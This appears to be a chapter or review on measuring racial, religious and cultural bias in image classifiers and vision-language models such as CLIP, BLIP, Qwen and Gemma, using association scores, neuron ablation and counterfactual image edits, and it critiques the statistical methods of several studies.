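Yes-or-no answers can exaggerate a small difference in scores, but only by a limited amount. If two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and differ by an effect size of 0.5, a cut-off can make their shares of "yes" answers differ by at most about 20 percentage points. Here the gap between white and Asian people was 94 points, so the answers must depend on a much sharper distinction than the one between "we" and "they". The answers also came from a version of BLIP trained to answer questions, and that training may have added further associations.

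A second question was "What state does this person live in?" BLIP answered "China" for 53.2% of Asian people and named an American state for every white person. "State" can also mean a country, so "China" makes some sense as an answer, but BLIP hardly ever named a country for the other groups. It placed about 91% of Latina/o people in California or New York, though it had called only 61.1% of them American. People can live in a state without being citizens, but the portraits contain no evidence of citizenship for any group.

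BLIP's captions show a similar pattern. They mentioned the race of Asian people in 13% to 37% of cases and of Black people in 2% to 18%, depending on a setting that controls how varied the wording is. They never mentioned that someone was white. When they mentioned a Black person's race, they usually used the term "African American", but they never used "Asian American" for anyone.

Another of the paper's arguments is weaker. Wolfe and Caliskan used each model to find the portraits that best matched "a photo of someone who lives in the state of" each American state. CLIP's results followed the census fairly closely but included too few white people. The researchers take this as a sign that the link between "American" and "white" does not simply come from white people being the majority. But Wolfe and Caliskan had used equal numbers of portraits from the four groups, so random selection would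 return about 25% white people for every state, far below their real share in most states. An imperfect ranking would therefore tend to include too few white people, whatever the model associates with America.

The objection from untrained networks applies less to these results. Untrained models would not consistently place white faces near "patriotic", because the sentence's embedding would point in an arbitrary direction, which might favour bright portraits in one model and dark ones in another. In the three trained models, all nine effect sizes for "patriotic" are positive, though they are not independent because the portraits are the same each time. An untrained control would still be useful, especially for the smaller effects.

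Brightness is an even poorer explanation for the answers about who is American. If darker skin led to "no", Black people should have received the fewest "yes" answers, but Asian people did. Clothing and background can't explain the gap either, because they were the same for everyone. BLIP must have linked nationality to faces, or to something that varies with them, such as hair. People hold the same stereotype, and BLIP applied it to individuals, so this is among the clearest evidence that a vision-language model has learned more than a link with clothing or background.

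In *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) blended portraits of Asian, Black and Latina/o people into portraits of white people in steps of 5% and measured how close each blend was to racial labels in CLIP. At the halfway point, 69.7% of the Black-white blends of women were closer to "Black" than to "white", and 89.1% of the Asian-white blends of women were closer to "Asian" than to "white". For men, the share was only 53.8% for Black-white blends, and the Asian-white and Latino-white blends showed no tendency toward the non-white label.

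In the Black-white series of men, the similarity to "Black" changed with the blend, while the similarity to "white" hardly changed and stayed close to that of "person". Wolfe and colleagues conclude that CLIP treats white as the default race. Captions could produce this pattern if they usually mention race only when someone is not white, as BLIP's captions do. In that case, "white" would carry little more information than "person". This could also help explain why CLIP so often prefers the non-white label for a blended face.

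### Matching faces to countries

If a model treats white people as American, it may also assign other groups to particular countries. In *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) had four models match photographs of faces to sentences such as "a person from China". One of them, BLIP-2, matched 67% of white faces to the United States and 80% of Black faces to the Democratic Republic of Congo.

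The first figure is less informative than it looks, because each racial group had its own list of eight to ten countries. The United States was on the lists for white and Black people only, so no model could match an Asian or Latina/o person to it. The figure for Black people is more informative, since BLIP-2 could have matched them to the United States, Brazil or Nigeria. But results differed between models, with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, favouring Ethiopia and Brazil for the same group.

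Madasu and colleagues also added traits to the sentences, as in "a lazy person from India". For Black people, BLIP-2 most often chose Ethiopia for "lazy" and "dangerous", and it chose the Democratic Republic of Congo more often for "hardworking" (91%) than for "criminal" (86%). These figures don't support the paper's claim that BLIP-2 linked every negative trait to the Democratic Republic of Congo. For South Asian people, BLIP-2 chose Bhutan for "honest" (83%), "criminal" (86%) and "lazy" (99%).

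When the same country is the best match for opposite traits, the trait probably doesn't determine the match. The sentence about Bhutan may be close to many South Asian faces, or to many pictures of any kind, whatever trait it mentions. To separate these effects, a tester could first subtract each country's average score over all faces, then check whether adding "criminal" raises the score for one country more than for the others. Without this correction, the experiment shows that models associate groups with a few countries, but provides little evidence about character traits.

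Classifiers with fixed labels have no country names to match, so a tester can only test whether their representations separate groups of people. Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, tested three ImageNet networks this way. They divided photographs of faces into 126 groups by race, age and gender, then trained a linear classifier to identify the group from the activations in one layer. Training a concept activation vector is similar but uses only two sets of pictures.

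In the middle layers, these classifiers separated their training faces very well but did poorly on new ones. Krug and Stober interpret this as a bias that exists but isn't general enough for a linear classifier. It is at least as likely that the classifiers memorised the training faces, because those layers produce more numbers per picture than there were training pictures, so a classifier can find some combination that fits almost any grouping. Only accuracy on new faces can show that the network represents the groups, and random guessing among the 126 groups would be right less than 1% of the time.

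The average activity of the layers differed most between age groups, especially for the youngest and oldest people, and less between races. Differences between men and women appeared mainly from ages 10 to 59, when hairstyles, make-up and beards differ most. ImageNet networks may therefore distinguish groups by such visible features without having a general representation of race or gender. The experiment doesn't test whether such a representation, if it exists, is linked to basketball or any other object.

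### Neurons that respond to a country

Studies of single neurons can show which part of a model connects a group with an idea. An association score can't, because it compares whole representations. Researchers record which pictures activate a neuron and check whether those pictures have anything in common besides their meaning.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares some of CLIP's neurons to cells in the human brain that respond to one person in any form, including a photograph, a drawing or the written name. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to a person in the costume, comic-book drawings and a picture of the word "spider". Other neurons respond in the same way to religions or regions of the world.

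A neuron that responds strongly to a sombrero, the written word "Mexico" and an unlabelled map of the country, but not to similar hats, words and maps from elsewhere, is better evidence of a group representation than any single association score. A high score for sombreros and Mexico could come from warm colours, bright sunlight or wide brims, which all the pictures in a set may share. The sombrero, the word and the map have almost no pixel patterns in common, so the simplest explanation is that the neuron responds to Mexico. An untrained network might respond to brightness, but it couldn't connect a country's name with its outline on a map.

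The evidence becomes stronger with every unrelated kind of cue, as long as the tester allows for the size of the search. Suppose a neuron that has nothing to do with Mexico has a 1 in 5 chance of responding to any one kind of Mexican cue (an invented figure). It would respond to four unrelated kinds with a probability of

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016.

That is small, but a search through 2,500 neurons would still turn up about four such cases by chance. The tester should therefore find candidate neurons with one set of pictures and confirm them with another.

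A neuron for a country becomes a sign of a stereotype when it also responds to an idea that people unfairly attach to the group. Besides CLIP's neuron for both immigration and Latin America, Wolfe and Caliskan mention the finding that CLIP neurons associate Muslims with terrorism. If pictures of mosques and of attacks activate the same neuron, either kind of picture could make a label that relies on that neuron more likely. But the label also depends on many other neurons, which could cancel the effect.

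A tester can find out whether a model uses such neurons by switching them off. Zhao and colleagues did this in three models that answer questions about pictures. They used pictures from 25 cultures, which they defined mostly by country and language. They asked all the questions in English so that the neurons would not simply reflect the language. They used half of the questions to find the neurons and the other half to test them, which guards against accidental matches.

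They counted how often each neuron was active while the model processed the pieces of text and picture in the questions it answered correctly. A neuron's score was the difference between the culture for which it was most often active and the runner-up:

margin = (share of pieces for the top culture) − (share for the second).

If a neuron was active for 40% of the pieces in questions about India and 15% of those in questions about Indonesia, the country with the next-highest rate, its margin for India would be 0.25. For each culture, the researchers selected the highest-scoring neurons, up to 1% of all the neurons they examined, and set their output to zero.

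In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, switching off these neurons lowered accuracy much more on questions about the same culture than on questions about others. It also changed 12.6% of answers about that culture and 4.3% of answers about others. Switching off a random 1% of neurons changed 4.7% of answers and barely affected accuracy. Pangea-7B, a multilingual model, showed a similar pattern, with accuracy falling by 4.3 percentage points on questions about the same culture and 0.7 points on others.

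The result depends on how the researchers chose the neurons. In Qwen, switching off the neurons whose activity for a culture differed most from their average over all cultures gave a similar pattern, with accuracy falling by 4.6 points on that culture and 1.3 on others. But when the researchers switched off the neurons that were most often active for a culture, accuracy rose by about one point for that culture and the others. Those neurons were probably active for almost every question. Results for individual cultures are less certain than the averages. Ireland had 163 test questions, so a drop of 5.5 points would be only about nine answers. Some effects also spread between cultures. For example, switching off the neurons for Egypt noticeably affected questions from the Oromo-speaking part of the Ethiopian set.

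In Qwen, whose language network has 28 layers numbered from 0, the selected neurons were most common in layer 0 and layers 6 to 8. Selection by margin also found some neurons scattered across the middle and later layers. The concentration in layer 0 should be interpreted cautiously, because that layer can do little to combine different cues. A neuron there could respond to a single word in the question, such as the name of a country or a dish, and still have a large margin. CLIP's region neurons respond to several kinds of cue, but this method doesn't require that.

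Zhao and colleagues also examined only the part of each model that writes the answer, not the network that first processes the picture. Their experiment therefore shows that some groups of neurons matter more for questions about one culture than about others, but it does not show that any of these neurons recognises the culture in a picture. CLIP's region neurons respond to many cues for a country, but this does not prove that a label depends on those neurons.

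Testing both properties on the same neurons would give much stronger evidence. A tester could search a vision-language model for neurons that respond to Mexican flags, maps, buildings and written names, leaving sombreros out of the search. If switching those neurons off made the model less likely to label a man in a sombrero "Mexican", the label would depend on a representation of Mexico and not only on the shape of his hat. If it also lowered his score for "immigrant", the same representation would be contributing to the stereotype.

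## Changing one detail of a picture and comparing the answers

Switching off neurons can show what a model's answers depend on, but it requires access to the model's internal workings. A counterfactual pair, two versions of a picture that differ in one detail, tests this without such access. The tester compares the model's answers to the two versions. This works on any system that accepts pictures, including commercial services.

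An association between a cue and a model's answer doesn't by itself show that the answer depends on the cue, because other things vary with it. If a model calls people in mosques "traditional" more often than people in churches, the building could be the reason, but the two sets of photographs probably also differ in the people's age, clothes and skin tone. Editing a photograph to put the same person in both buildings removes those differences. If the answer still changes, it depends on the building or on something else the edit altered.

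### From two answers to a measured effect

The tester edits one attribute of a picture, such as the type of hat, and checks that the new hat is recognisable and the rest of the picture is unchanged. The tester then asks the model the same question about both versions, measures how often the answer changes, and subtracts the rate at which answers change when the attribute stays the same.

That last step is necessary because models that write their answers usually choose words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When the temperature is near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable next word.

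Suppose the answer changes for 18% of 1,000 photographs after an edit, and for 15% when the tester asks about the same picture again. Only about 3 percentage points are then due to the edit, a sixth of the raw figure. The difference has a standard error of about

√(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 1,000 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 points, so it could still be chance. With 10,000 photographs, the standard error would be about 0.5 points and the effect would be clear.

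Simple subtraction can also hide an effect. Let p be the probability that the model answers "yes" to the original picture, and q the probability for the edited one. Two answers about the original differ with probability 2p(1 − p). An answer about the original and one about the edited picture differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the first from the second leaves

(q − p)(1 − 2p),

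which is zero whenever p is 0.5, however large the effect of the edit. A better baseline comes from asking twice about both versions and averaging the two rates of change. The difference is then (q − p)², which is zero only if the edit has no effect.

With this baseline, a difference of 3 points could mean that the edit completely reversed the answer for 3% of the photographs, or that it shifted the probability of an answer by about 17 points for all of them, since 0.17² ≈ 0.03. Asking about each photograph several times can distinguish these cases. If the tester already knows which answer matters, such as "gun", comparing how often each version receives it is simpler and also shows the direction of the effect.

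A classifier with fixed labels normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so running it again on the same picture provides no useful baseline. The tester instead measures how often the label changes after an edit that shouldn't matter, such as swapping one cap for a similar one, and subtracts that rate from the rate for the edit being tested.

### The thermometer and the gun

In April 2020, the research organisation AlgorithmWatch published a small test of Google Vision, a commercial service that labels pictures (Kayser-Bril, 2020, *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*). It reported that the service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer and "electronic device" to a similar picture of a light-skinned person. Like the matched basketball photographs, these were separate pictures,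 so they may have differed in more than skin tone.

AlgorithmWatch also tried an edit that avoided this problem. Google Vision labelled the original picture, of a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer, "gun". Kayser-Bril reports in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that it chose "tool" when the same hand had a light overlay. The overlay results date from 3 April, four days before the story appeared.

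Google apologised. Tracy Frey, a director at the company, called the result unacceptable and acknowledged its connection with racism. She also wrote that Google had investigated and found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones" and no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone. Google adjusted the service to return "gun" only at high confidence.

The edited picture is good evidence that the label depended on the overlay in this case. It doesn't show how often that happens, or whether darker skin usually makes "gun" more likely. Even if skin tone had no consistent effect, a single changed label would have an even chance of going in the expected direction. If the labels differed in ten pairs, and in nine of them the classifier labeled only the darker version "gun", a split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

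A tester who tries many pictures is likely to find one whose label changes after even a harmless edit. If such an edit changed the label in one picture out of 20, someone who tried 20 pictures would find at least one change 64% of the time. A striking pair of pictures is therefore a good reason to run a larger test on pictures chosen in advance.

An overlay also changes brightness and contrast, which may affect how clearly the thermometer stands out from the hand. To check this, a tester could photograph the thermometer held in a dark glove and then in a light one. If the classifier also answered "gun" for the dark glove, the label would depend on brightness rather than on anything specific to skin. The cause would then be a surface feature, but most of the errors would still occur in pictures of dark-skinned people.

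Google's reply is compatible with AlgorithmWatch's finding. Suppose the service mistook harmless objects for guns in 3% of pictures with dark-skinned hands and 1% of pictures with light-skinned hands (invented figures). The errors would occur across skin tones, as Google said, but they would be three times as common in pictures with dark-skinned hands. Frey's statement doesn't include the error rates for each skin tone that would show whether there was such a gap.

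Requiring more certainty for "gun" may also have removed the label while leaving the score dependent on the changed detail. If the two versions of a picture scored 0.80 and 0.55, a cut-off of 0.6 would give the label only to the first. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 would remove the label from both, but the scores would still differ by 0.25. Testers should compare scores as well as labels whenever a service provides them. Kayser-Bril makes a similar criticism of Google Photos, which labelled dark-skinned people "gorillas" in 2015. According to *Wired*, Google responded by no longer returning that label, even for gorillas.

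AlgorithmWatch later tried overlays on cartoon characters. In most cases, darkening a character's skin was enough for Google Vision to label it an animal instead of a human. The same article reports that an iPhone put pictures of Black people under "Animal", and had done the same with a white colleague's children. A system that erratic will change many labels whatever the edit, so a baseline is especially important.

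Counterfactual pairs can also test a company's claims about its software. BriefCam, whose video analysis software several European police forces use, told AlgorithmWatch that the software could not discriminate because it did not use skin tone as a variable. Kayser-Bril, in *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*, calls this a common misconception, since such systems find patterns that nobody specified. If an overlay on people's skin changed the output more than a harmless edit did, the output would depend on skin tone or brightness, even if the designers had not chosen either as a variable. None of the vendors or cities that AlgorithmWatch contacted had checked whether their system gave the same output for everyone.

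### The same person in different settings

In a much larger set of edited pictures, the person stays the same and the place changes. Researchers at the technology company Thoughtworks and their collaborators published this dataset, *Cultural counterfactuals*, in 2026. They used real photographs of places without people and generated 7,200 pictures of people of different races, ages and genders. An image-editing model then inserted each person into several places.

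| What varies | Settings | Sets | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 6 | 5,163 | 30,978 |
| Nationality | 8 | 2,669 | 21,352 |
| Wealth | 3 | 2,499 | 7,497 |

A set for religion, for example, shows the same person in a church, a mosque, a synagogue, a Hindu temple, a Buddhist temple and a Shinto shrine. For wealth, the settings are homes from Dollar Street, which the researchers grouped by recorded income into low, middle and high.

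The first study of these pictures collected more than nine million answers from five models. For questions about salary or rent, the researchers compared the figure for a person in each setting with that person's average over all settings. If a model suggested $50,000 in front of a mosque, $56,000 in front of a church and $53,000 on average (invented figures), the effect of the mosque would be −$3,000 and that of the church +$3,000. The settings affected salaries and rents, but not in the same way in every model. If all the models had simply learned one shared stereotype, their results should have agreed more.

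Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, used the same pictures to study which values models attribute to people. They asked nine models to list the pictured person's moral, ethical or political values "based on the depicted religious context", or the national or socioeconomic one. Each model answered each of three questions three times per picture, for a total of about 4.8 million answers.

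A photograph of someone in a mosque doesn't show what that person values, because the person might be a believer, an architect or a tourist. If the list changes when the same person appears in a church, the model has generalised from the setting to the individual, even if the generalisation is accurate on average. Howard and colleagues make the same point and suggest that refusing to answer may be better. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, refused in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of setting. None of the six main models refused in more than 27% of cases.

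Refusals can distort a comparison of pairs. Thoughtworks reports that some backgrounds made refusals much more common. If a tester discards every pair that includes a refusal, the remaining pairs will underrepresent the backgrounds that affected the model most, so counting a refusal as an answer is safer.

### How much of the change was noise

To compare two lists of values, Howard and colleagues measured their overlap:

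sensitivity = 1 − (number of values on both lists ÷ number of values on either list).

If a model answers "honesty, faith, charity, family" for the church and "honesty, faith, modesty, respect" for the mosque, the lists share two of six distinct values. The overlap is 0.33 and the sensitivity is 0.67. Identical lists have a sensitivity of 0, and lists with nothing in common have a sensitivity of 1.

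By this measure, LLaVA-v1.6 was the most sensitive model in most of the comparisons. But the researchers also compared lists that the model wrote about exactly the same picture. These lists can only differ because of randomness in the answers.

| Model | Same picture again | Different settings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
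| InternVL3 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Molmo | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

(Rounding explains the small discrepancies in the last column.)

For LLaVA-v1.6 and Molmo, the repeat rate accounted for at least 98% of the apparent sensitivity. The correction also reversed the order of the models, moving Qwen2.5-VL from the lowest sensitivity to the highest.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models ran at different temperatures. Qwen2.5-VL ran at almost zero, so its lists hardly changed when the researchers asked again. LLaVA-v1.6 and Molmo ran at 1, and their lists would presumably have varied less at a lower temperature. However, Gemma-3 also ran at 1, and its lists still varied considerably more between settings than within one.

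A high repeat rate also limits how large the corrected sensitivity can be. For LLaVA-v1.6, it could not have been above 0.11, because two lists about the same picture already differed by 0.89. A second analysis makes it less likely that noise hid a large effect. GPT-5.4 sorted the values into broad moral categories, such as care, loyalty and respect for authority. The mix of categories hardly changed between settings for LLaVA-v1.6 and Molmo, but it changed substantially for several other models.

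LLaVA-v1.6 and Molmo also recognised religious settings less reliably, identifying the right one in 52% to 58% of cases, compared with 75% to 86% for the other four models. Both still did far better than the 17% expected from guessing among six options, so they apparently recognised many of the settings without changing the values they attributed to the people in them.

Noise can affect other measures in the same way. The first study of the dataset used a score that is zero only if a model's answers are equally toxic for every setting. Random variation alone would almost always make that score positive, and a large difference is more likely to occur by chance when there are more settings. Thoughtworks also found that larger models gave more reproducible answers. Without a baseline, a larger model could seem less biased than a smaller one only because its answers are more consistent.

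### What changed with the setting

Averaging over many answers can reveal a consistent change even when individual lists are noisy. In Qwen2.5-VL, the share of values concerned with authority was 11% when a person appeared in a low-income home and 22% in a middle- or high-income one. The share concerned with loyalty was 15% in low-income homes, 9% in middle-income homes and 6% in high-income homes.

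Some changes resemble stereotypes. Howard and colleagues scored the lists with a dictionary of words that psychologists associate with warmth and competence. In Qwen3.6's lists of ethical values, the warmth score fell from 0.71 for low-income homes to 0.43 for high-income homes, while the competence score rose from 0.24 to 0.31. This matches the stereotype of rich people as competent but cold. The warmth score was also much lower for Hindu temples (0.52) than for churches (0.93).

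Howard and colleagues checked the models' assumptions against surveys in which people reported their own values. They ranked the settings by how often a model mentioned loyalty, authority or sanctity, and compared each ranking with the survey's. In all six models, the authority ranking of income groups tended to run opposite to the survey's. The researchers describe this as a reversal of the real pattern, in which people with lower incomes endorse authority more.

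The survey difference behind this claim is tiny. The average scores for authority were −0.65 for low, −0.68 for middle and −0.65 for high incomes, where a higher number means stronger support. Ranking the groups makes differences this small look large. The models do associate wealthier homes with authority, but the survey is better evidence that they exaggerate a difference than that they reverse one.

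The effect of wealth also depended on the person's appearance. The researchers counted how often a model put two income levels in the same order as the survey. Guessing would give 50%. Gemma-3 agreed with the survey 85% of the time for pictures of Black people and 19% for pictures of Middle Eastern people. Qwen3.6 agreed 11% of the time for Middle Eastern people and between 48% and 67% for the other groups.

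For Middle Eastern people, the models seem to have responded to wealth in a different direction than for other groups, even if the response was small. Howard and colleagues suggest that these models attribute faith, family and deference to Middle Eastern people whatever home they appear in, but if the home made no difference, agreement should be close to 50%, not 11%. The furniture alone is also unlikely to explain the pattern, because every group appeared in the same kinds of homes. An average over all groups would have hidden this difference.

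### Whether the picture or the question mattered

The question mentioned the setting, so some of the effect may have come from its wording. Howard and colleagues therefore repeated the study without pictures, telling the models, for example, that they were looking at a person in a Christian church, and checked whether agreement with the surveys changed. They concluded that nationality effects came mainly from the text, while religion and wealth effects depended strongly on the picture.

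The table gives the rank correlation between models and surveys, first with the picture and then with text only. The two nationality columns use different surveys, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the World Values Survey.

| Model | Wealth | Religion | Nationality (Moral Foundations) | Nationality (World Values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.33 → −0.02 | 0.41 → 0.04 | −0.07 → 0.17 | −0.03 → 0.06 |
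| Gemma-3 | 0.28 → 0.00 | −0.18 → 0.02 | 0.43 → 0.57 | 0.17 → 0.16 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 0.06 → −0.16 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.09 → 0.25 | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| Molmo | 0.50 → 0.10 | 0.06 → 0.01 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.45 → 0.06 |

The result for wealth is the most consistent, since agreement fell in all four models. The result for religion comes almost entirely from Qwen2.5-VL. For nationality, removing the picture improved agreement with the first survey in three models but greatly reduced agreement with the second survey in two models.

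These figures are also indirect evidence that the answers depend on the picture, because they measure how well the answers match a survey rather than how often they change. A picture could change every answer and leave the agreement the same. The text-only run was also small, with 918 answers, or nine for each setting and model. Rankings based on so few answers are noisy, and noise tends to push correlations towards zero, so the smaller sample could explain part of the drop for wealth and religion.

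A more direct test would name one country in the question and show another in the picture. If replacing the picture changed the answers but replacing the name did not, the answers would depend mainly on the picture. The tester could measure both effects in the same units.

The researchers also tested a shorter question without the instruction to use the setting. For ethical values and religion, Qwen2.5-VL's sensitivity fell from 0.60 to 0.23. The drop was smaller in Qwen3.6 (0.60 to 0.41) and Gemma-3 (0.69 to 0.60), but these figures include the noise from repeated answers. Most of the effect in Qwen2.5-VL therefore appeared only when the question included that instruction. A user who asks a neutral question would still see some of the effect, but much less.

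### When an edit changes more than intended

An image editor that moves a person into a new place, such as a mosque, can also change the person. It may adjust the light on their skin to match the room, alter their expression or give them different clothes. The classifier's answer might then change because of the clothes, while the tester attributes the change to the mosque.

Cultural Counterfactuals used several automatic checks on its edited pictures. The researchers used a version of CLIP to compare each picture with the original person and the original place, and discarded it if either similarity was too low. They also removed the person from the picture and asked a larger Qwen2.5-VL model to identify the setting. If the model couldn't, they discarded the picture and tried again, up to 25 times per round. Finally, people reviewed a random sample of 100 pictures.

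Each of these checks can miss something. A similarity score doesn't show what changed, and CLIP has social associations of its own. A sample of 100 pictures will reveal a common fault, but a fault that affects one picture in 100 has a 37% chance of not appearing in it. Because a Qwen model decided which settings were recognisable, the dataset may favour settings that the Qwen models in the study also recognise well.

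Howard and colleagues also checked whether worse edits could explain the unusual results for Middle Eastern people. The average similarity between the edited and original person was slightly higher for this group, at 0.910, than for the others, which ranged from 0.890 to 0.909. Poor editing is therefore an unlikely explanation, at least as far as CLIP can measure it.

A tester could check more directly whether the edit changed the person by reversing the check on the background. After the edit, the tester cuts the person out of the church picture and the mosque picture, puts both cut-outs on the same grey background and asks the original question again. If the answers still differ by more than the repeat rate, the edit changed the person in a way that affects the model's answers.

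Another check is to use the same editor to move the person from one church to another. The religion stays the same, but the picture still contains any traces the editor leaves, such as blurred outlines. Subtracting the rate at which answers change after this edit, instead of the rate for an unedited picture, removes the effect of those traces as well. It also provides a baseline for models that always give the same answer to the same picture.

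Even a perfect edit of the background changes many things at once. A mosque may have a carpet, open space and blue tiles where a church has benches and dark wood. If the classifier's answer changes, it is responding to something in that difference, which could be just the carpet. The same problem arises when testers place a dish from one country in a scene from another. Using many different mosques and churches helps separate these explanations. If the effect is similar for bright and dark mosques, seen from inside and outside, a single colour or texture is unlikely to explain it.

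Skin tone is easier to isolate than race, which people judge from a combination of features. Changing only the skin tone tests one of those features. Also changing the hair and the shape of the face comes closer to what people mean by race, but the result no longer shows which feature mattered. Making both edits to the same pictures would show the effect of skin tone alone and the effect of the combination.

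### Reasons as evidence

Vision-language models can also explain their answers. If these explanations were reliable, a tester could ask which cue led to an answer instead of editing the picture. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models (Student Abstract)* (Desai, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) examines explanations for guesses about people's jobs.

The study used 420 cropped photographs of faces, 30 for each of 14 combinations of race and gender, and tested five open models. Each model had to pick from 32 occupations, including "Criminal", even if the picture gave little evidence for any of them. In one version, the model gave only a label. In the others, it gave a label with a reason, or three ranked labels with reasons. The photographs came without the people's true occupations, so the researchers could not measure accuracy and looked instead at how unevenly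 the labels were spread over the groups.

All versions gave "Homemaker" and "Social Worker" more often to women, and "Criminal" and "Business Owner" more often to men. The models chose "Homemaker" or "Social Worker" more often for Indian women than for women of any other race. Asking for reasons did not remove these differences, but it lowered the highest counts for "Homemaker" and "Business Owner" and raised the highest count for "Social Worker". The count for "Criminal" across the five models fell from eight to five, which could easily be due to chance.

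The study is also a poor test of whether reasoning reduces bias, because the prompt asked for the label first and the reason second. These models write their answers in order, so the written reason came too late to affect the label. Any change in the label must have come from the request for a reason or from the different wording of the prompt. Testing reasoning itself would require the model to write the reason before choosing a label.

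The explanations do link specific visual cues to labels. Besides linking turbans to farming and hijabs to caregiving, they included a turban as a reason for "Criminal" from one model and for "Homemaker" from another. In a third example, the stated reasons for "Homemaker" were a woman's pink shirt and hat. Desai and colleagues argue that any association must come from the model's own bias because cropped faces leave no context, but the crops still contained hats, clothes and facial expressions, which can give information about a person.

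Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave smiling as a reason both when it labelled a man "Engineer" and when it labelled a woman "Homemaker". Smiling can't explain why the labels differed, so the explanations must be incomplete. Gender is an obvious candidate for the missing cause, but the two photographs differed in other ways too, so they don't prove that it was gender. Desai and colleagues conclude that the reasons often look like justifications added afterwards, and that cues missing from the explanations may still affect the model's answer.

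Counterfactual pairs could test this properly. A tester would remove a cue from each picture, see which answers change, and check whether the original explanations mentioned the cue. In an invented example, editing the turban out of 1,000 pictures changes 200 answers, while asking again about the unedited pictures changes 50. The edit therefore accounts for about 150 of the 200 changes. If only 60 of the original explanations for those 200 answers mention the turban, then at least 90 of the 150 explanations left out the cue that changed the answer.

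The opposite result is harder to interpret. If an explanation mentions the turban but the answer stays the same without it, the turban may have had no influence, or the man's beard may have been enough to produce the same answer. The tester would have to remove the beard alone, then both, before concluding that the explanation was wrong.

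## Foods, people and places from different countries in one picture

Howard and colleagues showed that a model's answers changed with the background, but they couldn't show which answers were right because nobody knows what the people in their pictures value. Objects with a known origin avoid this problem. Pad thai is a Thai dish wherever someone photographs it. If a model calls it Thai on a white plate and French in front of the Eiffel Tower, the second answer is wrong, probably because of the tower.

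In a conflict test, each picture contains a target object from one country and a distractor from another, and the tester asks only which country the target is from. The model can keep the answer it gave for the target alone, switch to the distractor's country, or switch to a third country. A switch to a third country suggests that the distractor made the target harder to recognise, as any clutter might. A switch to the distractor's country suggests that the model associates the distractor with that country and that this association affected its answer about the target.

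The usual conflict test for classifiers with fixed labels is Waterbirds, a set of pictures that includes waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding guidance from language during training improved results on this test. The tests below similarly combine foods, people and places from different countries, but use models that answer in words.

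### Dishes in foreign surroundings

*World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces CultureMix, the largest of these tests, which uses photographs of 247 dishes from 30 countries. The researchers cut each dish out of its photograph and put it on a white background. They then placed the dish beside a second dish, in front of a street or landmark, or both. The 50 backgrounds came from five continents. Image-editing models blended the dishes into the scenes, and people checked the results and replaced faulty pictures.

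The researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and eight open models to name the dish and the country it is most closely associated with. The table gives the average accuracy of all ten models.

| Picture | Number of pictures | Correct country | Correct dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish alone | 988 | 26.1% | 17.0% |
| With a second dish | 948 | 25.2% | 15.7% |
| With a background | 12,350 | 12.2% | 8.7% |
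| With both | 9,480 | 14.6% | 9.8% |

Adding a second dish made little difference, but adding a background lowered GPT-5's accuracy at identifying the country from 48.7% to 25.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 45.7% to 28.6%.

The low scores for dishes shown alone are partly due to doubtful labels. CultureMix lists karaage (Japanese fried chicken) as Kenyan, khachapuri (a Georgian cheese bread) as Sudanese, and edikang ikong (a Nigerian soup) as German. A model that names the usual country of origin for these dishes gets no credit.

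A second measure avoids this problem by comparing each answer with the same model's answer for the dish alone. On average, 15% of answers moved to the distractor's country, and another 12% to a different country on the distractor's continent. Backgrounds again had more effect, moving about 40% of answers towards the distractor, compared with about 20% for a second dish.

The average of 15% for answers naming the distractor's country is stronger evidence than the average of 12% for answers naming another country on its continent. Suppose that 60% of answers changed and that the new ones were spread evenly over 30 countries on five continents (invented figures). By chance, only 2% of all answers would then name the distractor's country, but about 10% would name another country on its continent. The 12% could therefore be mostly chance.

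When the background was a landmark, Qwen3-VL-8B named none of the dishes correctly and the 32B version named only 0.3%, compared with 6.7% and 8.6% when it was a street. They may have named the landmark instead of the food. Both also switched to the distractor's country unusually often, in 26.6% and 23.3% of cases. Without these two models, the average switching rate would be about 12% or 13% instead of 15%, but the fall in accuracy with a background would hardly change, at 13 points instead of 14.

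### Clutter or cultural association

A distractor could lower accuracy simply by adding something else to look at. To test this, Kim, Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with four objects that have no particular nationality: an apple, a car, a pair of scissors and a teddy bear. They measured how inconsistent the answers were using entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers that name a given country. Entropy is 0 if a model always names the same country for a dish. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 if the answers are split evenly between two countries.

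| Picture | Average of ten models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish alone | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| With a neutral object | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| With a second dish | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| With a background | 2.19 | 1.99 | 1.63 |

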